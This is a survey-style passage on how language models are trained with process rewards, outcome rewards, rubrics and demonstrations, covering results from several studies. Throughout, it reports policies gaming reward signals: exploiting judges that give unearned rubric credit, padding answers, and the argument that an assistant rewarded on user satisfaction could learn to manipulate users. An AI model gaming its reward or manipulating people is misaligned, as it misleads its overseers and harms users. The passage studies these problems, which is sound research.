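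Token-level scores don't locate omissions either, because missing information could still appear in the next sentence. In Nikulkov's analysis of rejected answers, the reward model's score responded early to false statements but much later to missing information. The score often jumped at the last token, when the answer could no longer add anything.

People can have the same difficulty. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team's paper on training coding agents, observes that people often can't say everything they expect until they see an example that lacks it. An annotator marking up one piece of medical advice may not notice that it leaves out a warning about a drug interaction, but would notice if a second answer included the warning. Comparing whole answers can therefore reveal faults that annotators would miss when marking a single answer.

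## Labelling each step of a solution

A solution to a maths problem already comes in steps, so annotators looking for errors don't have to agree on where a faulty passage begins and ends. Most maths problems also have a known answer, so researchers can compare feedback on the final answer with feedback on the steps.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Suppose a baker makes 6 trays of 8 rolls and sells 30 of them. A policy is asked how many are left and writes "6 × 8 = 46. 46 − 30 = 18." The answer is right, but only because the first step is 2 too low and the second is 2 too high.

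An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so this solution gets the full reward and training makes both mistakes more likely. A process reward is the sum of the rewards for individual steps, and neither step here would receive a reward.

An outcome reward model learns to predict whether the final answer is right, while a process reward model learns from labels that mark each step as correct or incorrect. The process reward model gives each step a probability p of being correct, and its loss is −log p for a step labelled correct and −log(1 − p) for one labelled incorrect.

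To rank whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step probabilities into one score. If the probabilities are 0.99, 0.98, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.95, the score is 0.53 using their product or 0.60 using their minimum.

If each probability assumes that the earlier steps are right, the product is the chance that the whole solution is right. The product favours short solutions because small doubts add up. Twenty steps at 0.97 have a product of 0.54, about the same as the example, although none of them looks doubtful. The minimum for those twenty steps is 0.97. Using the minimum favours solutions without an obvious weak step, however long they are, but it ignores every weak step except the worst. If the last step in the example also fell to 0.60, the minimum would stay the same and the product would drop to 0.33.

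### The first comparison

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. They used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained one version of the model to imitate human-written solutions, which they counted as process feedback because the solutions show every step. They gave the other version five worked examples, then trained it on the solutions it wrote that reached the right answer.

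For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model determined which one to keep. The last column shows how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step:

| Policy trained on | Solution chosen by | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
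| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers as training on labels for each step, but more of them came from faulty reasoning. In one solution, the policy reached the right total of 12 face masks after writing that there are "2 days in a day".

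The last column is imprecise because raters often disagreed about whether a step was wrong, even on school problems. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to object and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

To train the process reward model, annotators compared solutions with a reference and marked the first major mistake. The researchers labelled all the steps before it as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

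These labels made little difference, because the outcome reward model had learned to judge steps without them. Its step scores matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step is easier for a model than working out the answer. The results were again almost the same when they trained policies further against each reward model. With the outcome reward model, the policies gave wrong answers 12.7% of the time, and 3.4% of their right answers relied on wrong steps. With the process reward model, the figures were 12.9% and 3.8%.

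### 800,000 step labels

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with harder problems and far more labels. A model built from GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Annotators labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, and for nearly all of the data they stopped at the first negative step. They knew the final answer but had no reference solution. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of the test items. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

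The researchers mostly chose to label solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current process reward model. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions, so labelling the steps corrects a mistake. If the model gives a wrong step a 95% chance of being correct, the label produces a gradient of 0.95 on that step's logit, compared with 0.02 for an error to which the model already gives only a 2% chance of being correct. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful. The method needs an answer key, so a developer couldn't use it directly for open-ended questions.

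To test the reward models, Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and kept the highest-scoring solution to each. The process reward model chose a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, the outcome reward model for 72.4% and a majority vote for 69.6%. Scoring each solution by the minimum of its step scores instead of their product lowered the process reward model's result only slightly, to 77.6%.

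The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from, so it was more robust to strong optimisation. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome reward model did slightly worse with more solutions, because some of the extra ones were wrong but scored highly. The process reward model didn't have this problem. However, the researchers used the reward models only for best-of-n selection and didn't train a policy against them.

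The two reward models had also trained on different solutions. For a fairer test, the researchers used the large process reward model in place of the annotators to label one set of solutions in different ways, then trained smaller reward models on these labels. The models trained on step labels performed best at every dataset size.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Lightman and colleagues think the main difference is the number of step labels, since they had about 80 times as many as Uesato and colleagues. In their smaller experiment, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, which fits the earlier result. With equal numbers of solutions, step labels did better than outcome labels.

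The difficulty of the problems probably matters as well. An outcome reward model can learn which steps tend to go wrong on school problems. But most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so marking a whole solution wrong provides little information. A step label also shows where the error is.

The studies also measured different things. Uesato and colleagues found the largest differences in the reasoning behind right answers. Lightman and colleagues graded only final answers, so their results don't show how often the chosen solutions reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

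### Labelling steps by completing the solution

Human step labels are expensive because annotators need to understand the mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with an automatic estimate of how likely each step is to lead to the right answer. They cut a solution off after a step, had a model finish it eight times and checked the final answers. If three of the eight answers are right, the step gets a soft label of 3/8. The hard label is 1 if any completion reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise.

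They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, without annotators. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO, giving a reward after each step, and compared them with policies trained against an outcome reward model:

| Policy and test | Before training | Outcome reward model | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
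| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |

Step rewards did better than a learned outcome reward model in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The comparisons didn't include reinforcement learning on checked final answers, so they don't show whether step rewards would beat it.

Completions measure whether a step can still lead to the right answer, but a wrong step sometimes can. After "6 × 8 = 46", a model could still reach 18 by correcting the mistake or making a second one. If each completion has a 10% chance of reaching 18, at least one of the eight succeeds 57% of the time, which gives the wrong step a hard label of 1. A sound step in a hard problem might also have only a 10% chance of leading to the right answer. All eight completions then fail 43% of the time, which gives the sound step a label of 0.

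### Asking a model to find the error

A strong model can instead read the solution and check each step directly. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) compared this method with completions and human labels. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions with both automatic methods, using Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, and took the human labels from PRM800K. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on each set of labels.

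They tested error location on ProcessBench, whose score is the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first error, and the share of sound solutions that it accepts. They also used each reward model to choose among eight solutions:

| Source of step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench score | Right answers, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
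| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Majority vote, no reward model | – | – | 66.2% |

Human labels were best for locating errors, although there were fewer of them and they covered only MATH problems. The model trained on completions did especially badly on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench. It found the first error in 12% of flawed solutions and accepted 54% of sound ones, while the model trained on human labels found the first error in 30% and accepted 86%. The low acceptance rate would be expected if sound steps on hard problems often get a label of 0.

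The only human judgement in completion labels is the answer key. Nikulkov's reward model, which also learned only from final answers, did slightly better (44.9), but it used a different base model.

The order in the best-of-8 column is reversed, and none of the reward models beat a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the test, which checks only final answers. The policy often reached correct answers through faulty steps, especially on hard problems, so a reward model can score lower for rejecting faulty reasoning. On ProcessBench solutions with correct answers but faulty steps, a model trained on the original Math-Shepherd data found the error in 4% of cases, compared with 38% for the one trained on human labels.

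A developer who picks process reward models by their best-of-n results may therefore end up with models that act as outcome reward models. Four published process reward models gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, so their scores often reflected the answer more than the reasoning.

The kind of label also affects how to combine the scores. A completion-based score already estimates the chance that the whole solution will succeed. If that chance is 0.5 after each of three steps, it is still 0.5 at the end, but multiplying the three scores gives 0.125. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for models trained on completions, and the product or minimum for models trained on human or judge labels.

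### Combining the two automatic methods

Completions and a model judge make different kinds of mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions where both methods located the error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed this filter. A reward model trained on them located errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

Their final 7-billion-parameter model, which also used this filter, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 using the human labels in PRM800K. This doesn't show that the automatic labels were more accurate, because PRM800K was also smaller, covered a narrower range of problems and contained solutions by a different model.

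The effect on best-of-8 selection was smaller. The final model selected a right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 66.2% for the vote. A version with 72 billion parameters reached 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for an outcome reward model of the same size.

Zhang and colleagues simply asked OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model, to find the first error in each solution. It scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, higher than any of the process reward models. A developer with a strong reasoning model may therefore not need to train a separate model to locate errors, though running the reasoning model on every solution could cost more.

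Researchers can also create errors at known locations. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic verification to build chains of reasoning with a controlled first error, much as OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs to train CriticGPT. Like those bugs, these errors may differ from the mistakes that policies make on their own.

### What reasoning models train on

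The Chinese company DeepSeek did not use step labels to train R1, the reasoning model with the best-known public training method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero, by rewarding correct final answers and the required format. A program compared maths answers with the answer key and ran code against tests. Training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

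The training algorithm, GRPO, sampled 16 answers to each question and gave every answer the advantage

(reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and each right answer earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including any wrong steps in a solution that reached the right answer by luck. Training over many attempts will still favour sound steps if they lead to right answers more often than wrong steps do. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million sampled answers, none of which needed step labels.

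DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they judged outcomes or steps, because policies learned to exploit them in large-scale training and retraining them took substantial resources. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports two more reasons from DeepSeek's account, that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and that the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to determine. DeepSeek did use learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, where it had no answer key.

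Less is known about what other leading developers do. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), people believe that OpenAI uses process reward models as well as outcome rewards, but this is an inference from its published research, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained o1 and o3. The best-documented recipe mainly uses checked final answers as the reward, but public evidence doesn't show whether the strongest closed models are also rewarded for individual steps.

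Some mathematical tasks, such as writing proofs, have no final answer to check. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), DeepSeek therefore trained a model to find faults in proofs and used it to train the model that writes the proofs. It also added a second check on whether the reported faults were real, which greatly reduced invented ones. DeepSeek returned to judging the reasoning with a learned model because it would otherwise have had no usable reward.

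### How policies exploit step rewards

Policies can exploit step rewards even when the judge makes no mistakes. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) trained a small language model to find the smallest sufficient set of features, with a program that could check its work exactly. The reward gave more weight to including every necessary feature than to leaving out unnecessary ones. Within 25 training steps, the reward rose slightly, but the share of answers with exactly the smallest set fell from 58% to 33%. The policy had learned to include unnecessary features, so the researchers changed the reward to penalize each one.

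In Wu and colleagues' experiment with span labels, policies could gain reward by adding text. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy can also exploit errors in a learned process reward model.

Some developers limit the risk by restricting when step rewards count. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a method for code that rewards good reasoning only if the finished program is correct, so the policy gains nothing from plausible reasoning that leads to a broken program. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) does the opposite in training an agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools. It scores partial progress only on failed attempts, because successful ones already meet all its criteria. The scores distinguish near misses from complete failures, but they also let the policy earn reward for attempts that don't work.

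### Step rewards outside mathematics

Most research on process reward models still concerns formal reasoning, where logic can determine whether a step is correct, according to *PRO-Step* (2026). Lightman and colleagues also tested some science questions, and their process reward model chose more correct answers than the outcome reward model in chemistry (80.0% against 68.9%) and physics (86.7% against 77.8%). But they used only 60 chemistry and 45 physics questions, all with easily checked answers. OpenAI said in a post about the study, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, that it didn't know how far the results would apply beyond mathematics.

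Researchers have since built process reward models for other subjects. *BioPRM* (2026) checks each step of a biological laboratory protocol and cites similar work in medicine and science. However, a model that can find faulty steps won't necessarily train a better policy.

Agents have more to gain from step rewards because they may take many actions before anyone can tell whether they have succeeded. If 16 attempts at a task all fail, they get the same outcome reward, and GRPO gets no training signal from them. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that long training runs can stall or collapse when rewards are sparse and hard to verify.

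There is some evidence that step rewards help agents. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) describes earlier work in which rewarding only the final outcome gave agents too little information to improve their choice of tools. In another system, rewards for the relevance and efficiency of each search led to better answers with fewer rounds of searching. Researchers wrote the rules for these rewards, so the result supports more frequent feedback but doesn't show that human step labels would work as well.

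*AgentProcessBench* (2026) uses human step labels to test how well 20 language models judge agents' actions. The models tended to be too generous and had trouble recognising steps that neither helped nor hurt. Even so, combining step judgements with outcome judgements improved best-of-n selection.

*PRO-CUA* (2026) trains a computer-use agent on such judgements. A model looks at the task, the previous actions and the proposed next action, and grades that action as acceptable or not. The paper argues that training tolerates mistakes in these grades better than best-of-n does, because training combines grades from many situations, while in best-of-n one wrong grade can make the agent carry out the wrong action. This argument is a good one if the mistakes are random, but the policy would still learn any consistent bias in the grades.

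It is also harder to say what makes an agent's action correct. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that researchers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome, much as Math-Shepherd does with completions. This could remove one of the main safety benefits of step rewards. Uesato and colleagues argue that an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could learn to manipulate them into giving higher ratings. If people judge each action on its own merits, a manipulative action gets no reward for the higher ratings that follow. But if each action's reward is an estimate of the eventual rating, the assistant is again rewarded for manipulation.

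## Judging against written criteria

Step labels suit work with steps that someone can judge right or wrong. Medical advice rarely has such steps, but a physician can still say in advance what a good answer to a particular question should contain and must avoid. A rubric is a written list of such criteria, often with a weight for each.

With a rubric, the judge answers several narrow questions instead of one broad one. The judge is usually a language model, so people write the criteria instead of labelling the answers. A preference label covers only two answers to a prompt, while the judge can use a rubric to score every answer the policy writes to it. A rubric can also penalise omissions, which annotators can't highlight because they aren't in the text.

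### Adding up the criteria

Suppose a user asks about taking a painkiller with a blood thinner, and the rubric has three criteria:

- +10 if the answer warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding
- +5 if it tells the user to ask a pharmacist first
- −8 if it recommends a dose above the safe limit

Suppose an answer gives the warning, doesn't mention the pharmacist and recommends too high a dose. It meets the first criterion (10 points) and the third (−8 points), so it earns 2 points. The maximum is 10 + 5 = 15 points, so its score is 2/15, or about 0.13.

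*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses another formula, which gives credit for each fault the answer avoids and divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs. The same answer then scores 10/23, or 0.43. Under GRPO, every answer gets the same advantage with either formula, because both scores rise linearly with the net points and GRPO standardises the rewards within each group of answers. This no longer holds if the developer rounds negative scores up to zero.

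An answer that meets all three criteria, including the penalised one for a dangerous dose, earns 7 points, and a cautious one that only refers the user to a pharmacist earns 5. With these weights, training would favour the dangerous answer unless the penalty were larger than 10. A developer can avoid the arithmetic by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. The judge can then treat a dangerous dose as decisive, but it is harder to see how it weighed the criteria.

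### From general rules to physicians' criteria

Sparrow, a chatbot DeepMind built in 2022, used an early version of the method. People wrote its rules and still labelled its answers. Annotators tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule, such as the rule against pretending to be human, and then judged whether it had. DeepMind trained a model to predict these judgements and used it in the reward alongside ordinary preference labels.

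Constitutional AI had a model apply written principles, but its reward for harmlessness came from choices between two whole answers. For its rule-based rewards in 2024, OpenAI had a model make narrower judgements, checking short statements about an answer, such as that it contained an apology or lectured the user. OpenAI then combined the results into a reward for safety training.

These rules applied to many conversations at once, but HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots that OpenAI released in 2025, has a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations. A group of 262 physicians wrote the roughly 48,000 criteria, and a language model checks whether an answer meets them. An answer's score is its net points divided by the maximum possible, as in the 2/15 example.

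OpenAI tested the grading by comparing the model's verdicts with those of physicians, and found that the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. Mahmoud and colleagues report something similar for three newer models. Measured against human graders on medical and science criteria, the models had macro-F1 scores of 79 to 81 out of 100, which is in the range of agreement between people. (Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria.)

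That may be good enough for a test, but judging is harder in training because the policy learns to repeat whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

### Training against a rubric

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics to train policies. They collected about 40,000 medical and science questions with reference answers and had OpenAI's models write a rubric for each question, usually with seven or eight criteria. Each criterion was labelled essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.9).

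The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question. GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, judged them against the rubric, and GRPO turned the scores into advantages. For comparison, the researchers trained other policies on a single score from 1 to 10, which the same judge gave without a rubric.

Rubrics worked better than single scores, by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

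The HealthBench gain probably overstates the improvement. HealthBench is a set of rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini judged both the training answers and the test answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have scored well on both. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so it doesn't share this problem. Gunjal and colleagues did not compare rubrics with a reward model trained on preference labels, so their results don't show which is the better use of an annotator's time.

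### Who should write the criteria

In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the policy learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, imitated | 20.4% |
| Single score | 23.9% |
| Single score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria written by a model | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by a model that sees a reference answer | 35.9% |
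| Criteria written by physicians | 34.8% |

Adding a reference answer to the single score raised the result by 7.8 points, and replacing the single score with a model's criteria raised it by 8.1. Doing both raised it by 12 points. Much of the expert's contribution therefore seems to be knowledge of the right answer, which a model can turn into criteria.

The physicians' criteria did no better than the model's, even though they had the advantage of coming from the same project as the test's own criteria. The 1.1-point gap is too small to show that the model's criteria are better. In another of the paper's comparisons, what appears to be the same recipe with model-written criteria scored 37.2%, so results can differ by more than a point between runs.

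In that other comparison, removing the weights raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the pitfalls were too vague to help, because predicting how a model will go wrong takes experience and knowledge of the subject.

One of their science rubrics, which no expert checked, repeats an error that an expert would probably have caught in a minute. The question is how well boric acid dissolves in ethanol and benzene, and how "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of emulsifiers, might affect solubility. The rubric gives 4 points for explaining how immulcifiers work. The reference answer is only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol, so the model had to supply six of the seven criteria itself. Gunjal and colleagues did not test rubrics that a model drafts and an expert corrects.

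### Judges that give credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, studied what happens when the training judge makes mistakes. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models not used in training checked the results. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, compared with about 5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

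At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the policy had just begun to receive credit for were unmet according to all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the newly gained credit was unearned. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

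On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Using larger policies did not help, as those with 14 and 32 billion parameters received unearned credit at about the same rate as the small one.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred claims that were not in the answer, or gave credit when an answer mentioned the right topic but not the required point. Limiting each criterion to a single, explicit requirement should reduce the first kind of mistake. For example, "warns of bleeding and lists the symptoms" would become two criteria.

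Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The training judge's reward didn't show when to stop, because it kept rising until the end or close to it.

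### Rubric dropout

A policy trained against fixed rubrics can learn tricks that earn credit on many of them. For example, if many rubrics include "well-organized", the policy can meet that criterion each time by opening with a bulleted summary. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make such tricks less reliable by leaving out a random part of the rubric at each training step.

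The remaining criteria are the same for all 16 answers to a prompt, so that the comparison within the group stays fair. Suppose answer A leads its group by 4 points because of a single criterion, and answer B leads by 4 points because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If the developer drops each criterion half the time, both leads average 2 points. But A's lead is either 4 or 0, while B's is between 1 and 3 points seven times out of eight. An answer that is better in several ways therefore gets a steadier reward than one that is better in only one. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

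They trained policies on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policies on questions from other datasets and had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, grade the answers. With the full rubric, both judges' grades for the medical policy rose until about step 240. After that, GPT-4o-mini's grade kept rising to 72%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from its peak of 31.2%.

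These are the stronger judge's grades for the 8-billion-parameter policies:

| Questions and training | Best grade | Average grade, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout made the decline smaller but did not prevent it. On science questions, the policy trained with dropout fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 for the ordinary policy. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout. But to find the peak, a developer has to keep paying for the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much per token, while dropout costs almost nothing. A September 2026 blog post by Scale Labs describes dropout as a one-line fix.

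Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because too few remained to cover every aspect of a good answer. Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method, because if two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together improved the results further. The opposite approach, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers, did worse than the ordinary rubric.

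Yang and colleagues ran each condition once, and no person judged the answers. The stronger judge also checked answers against written criteria, so its grade can fall when the policy fools the weaker judge, but not when an answer gets worse in a way those criteria don't mention.

### What a list leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this second kind of failure in the medical policy trained with the stronger judge. They had their panel of three models compare its answers with those of the untrained model, once with the rubric and once without. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

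The panel also rated the answers for separate qualities on a scale from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. After training, the answers were longer and made more claims, including more false ones. AI judges often favour long answers, so this panel's preference for the shorter ones is notable, though no people compared the two sets.

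The cause may be an imbalance in the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for including something had 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check whether it is true or free of faults had 8.6%. During training, the policy's success rate rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the first kind and fell slightly on the second. Even in HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the first kind has 76.1% of the weight. Rubric writers can easily list the facts an answer should mention, but they can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might say.

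The researchers only observed that these changes happened together. To test the explanation, they would have to train policies on rubrics that give more weight to faults. A penalty for each false claim might help more than a longer list, since it would cover falsehoods that nobody predicted. But it would need a judge that can check facts.

Experts can predict many of the faults they will later object to. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), a test of AI agents on open research problems, scientists wrote criteria before seeing any of the AI-generated papers. The criteria covered 97% of the major weaknesses that experts then raised as reviewers. One complaint the criteria missed was that a paper failed to tell a story. The test's designers leave such judgements to people. Gaps in the criteria matter more in training than in testing, because a policy can drift towards the faults they miss.

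Experts may also judge less well with a list of criteria than without one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to grade legal answers, includes a study in which attorneys assessed answers written at three levels of quality. The rank correlation was 0.91 when attorneys compared answers in pairs, but only 0.15 when they used a rubric (1 would be perfect). The study reused rubrics from a vendor, so better criteria might have narrowed the gap. Still, the result suggests that attorneys comparing answers can draw on qualities they recognise but their criteria don't capture.

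### Fitting the criteria to expert writing

Good writing is one quality that people recognise more easily than they can define. Li, Jin and colleagues studied it at Meta in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), work that the company first described in September 2026. They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from good computer-science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length.

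Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 then judged the replacements against the originals. They preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote it and which judged. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped to design, the replacement won every time. These rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so a section scored higher if it crammed in the whole paper and lower if its authors had deliberately left things out.

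Li and colleagues assumed that the expert's section was better and looked for criteria that would agree:

1. A model writes a rubric for each missing section, following general instructions.
2. A judge scores the expert's section and the model's replacement against the rubric.
3. Another model sees the scores and the cases where the replacement won, and revises the instructions to widen the expert's lead.

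They repeated this seven times with sections from eight papers, and checked each revision on five other papers. On those five, the expert's average lead rose from −4.2 to +2.76 points. Under the new rubrics, sections scored higher if they kept to their own purpose and their details were carefully chosen.

A rubric could also do this by detecting signs of human authorship unrelated to quality. The researchers told the revising model to avoid such signs and tested the rubrics on human papers of different quality. Experts led GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on well-written papers, 0.95 on average ones and 0.37 on poor ones. If the rubrics had only been detecting human authorship, the leads should have been about equal.

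They then trained Qwen3.5-27B against the rubrics. After one round, it scored 11.0 on a scale where the human originals score 10. But on a second set of rubrics, fitted to its remaining faults, its score fell from 10.4 to 7.0 because the training had worsened qualities that only the second set covered. After training on both sets, it scored at least 9.6 on each of three sets, including one it had never trained on, while the untrained model's lowest score was 8.1.

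Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced on X that they had "solved the AI slop problem", according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026). The human evidence for this claim is 38 blind comparisons by the researchers. They preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's by 16 to 2 in tests using their own papers, and preferred its story continuations by 19 to 1.

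A result as lopsided as 16 to 2 would happen by chance less than once in 700 tries, so the small sample is not the main weakness. The judges had developed the method and knew what it was supposed to improve, which may have influenced them even though the labels were hidden. They also compared the trained model only with its untrained version. The tests support the claim that training improved the writing, but the rubric scores also put that writing close to the expert originals, and the tests don't show whether readers would agree.

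The method also worked less well for Wikipedia sections than for stories. Training raised the rubric score for stories from 2.8 to 8.2, but only from 2.7 to 4.0 for Wikipedia sections. Every large frontier model in the comparison scored at least 6.1 on Wikipedia sections. Li and colleagues think the judge they used in training was too weak to tell good Wikipedia writing from bad.

Even the successful story model changed in a way its rubric score did not reflect. Its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. When the researchers added a small program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, punctuation and paragraphing, the average fell to 20 words and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

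Meta's method compares the policy's writing with finished texts, so no expert reads what the policy writes during training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) train against an AI-generated reward until the policy begins to exploit it. They then pause to collect expert comments on a small number of new answers, and update the reward before continuing. If sentences double in length, an expert can object even if the original criteria didn't mention sentence length.

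## Using demonstrations to learn what people want

An expert who objects to a sentence in a model's answer can also write a better one. This demonstration can include content that no model has produced, while a preference label only ranks two existing answers, both of which may be bad.

### A choice from every possible answer

To put demonstrations and comparisons on the same scale, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both as choices. In a comparison, the annotator chooses between the two answers on the screen. In a demonstration, the person chooses from everything they could have written. In both cases, the probability of choosing answer c is

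exp(b × r(c)) / Σ exp(b × r(option))

where r is the reward, the sum runs over all the options, and b measures how reliably the person picks options with a high reward. At b = 0 the choice is random, and at a very large b the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and b = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose only the answers A, B and C are possible, and the learner is considering two hypotheses about what the person wants. Under one, the rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Under the other, they are 0, 1 and 2. With b = 1, the evidence is:

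| What the person does | Probability if rewards are 2, 1, 0 | Probability if rewards are 0, 1, 2 | Odds for 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes A | 67% | 9% | 7.4 to 1 |
| Prefers A to B | 73% | 27% | 2.7 to 1 |
| Prefers A to C | 88% | 12% | 7.4 to 1 |

Writing A is much stronger evidence than preferring A to B, but no stronger than preferring A to C. Part of the advantage of a demonstration is therefore that the developer doesn't have to choose which answers to compare. That choice would be easy with three answers, but a real prompt has an enormous number of possible replies, and the developer may not know which comparison would be informative.

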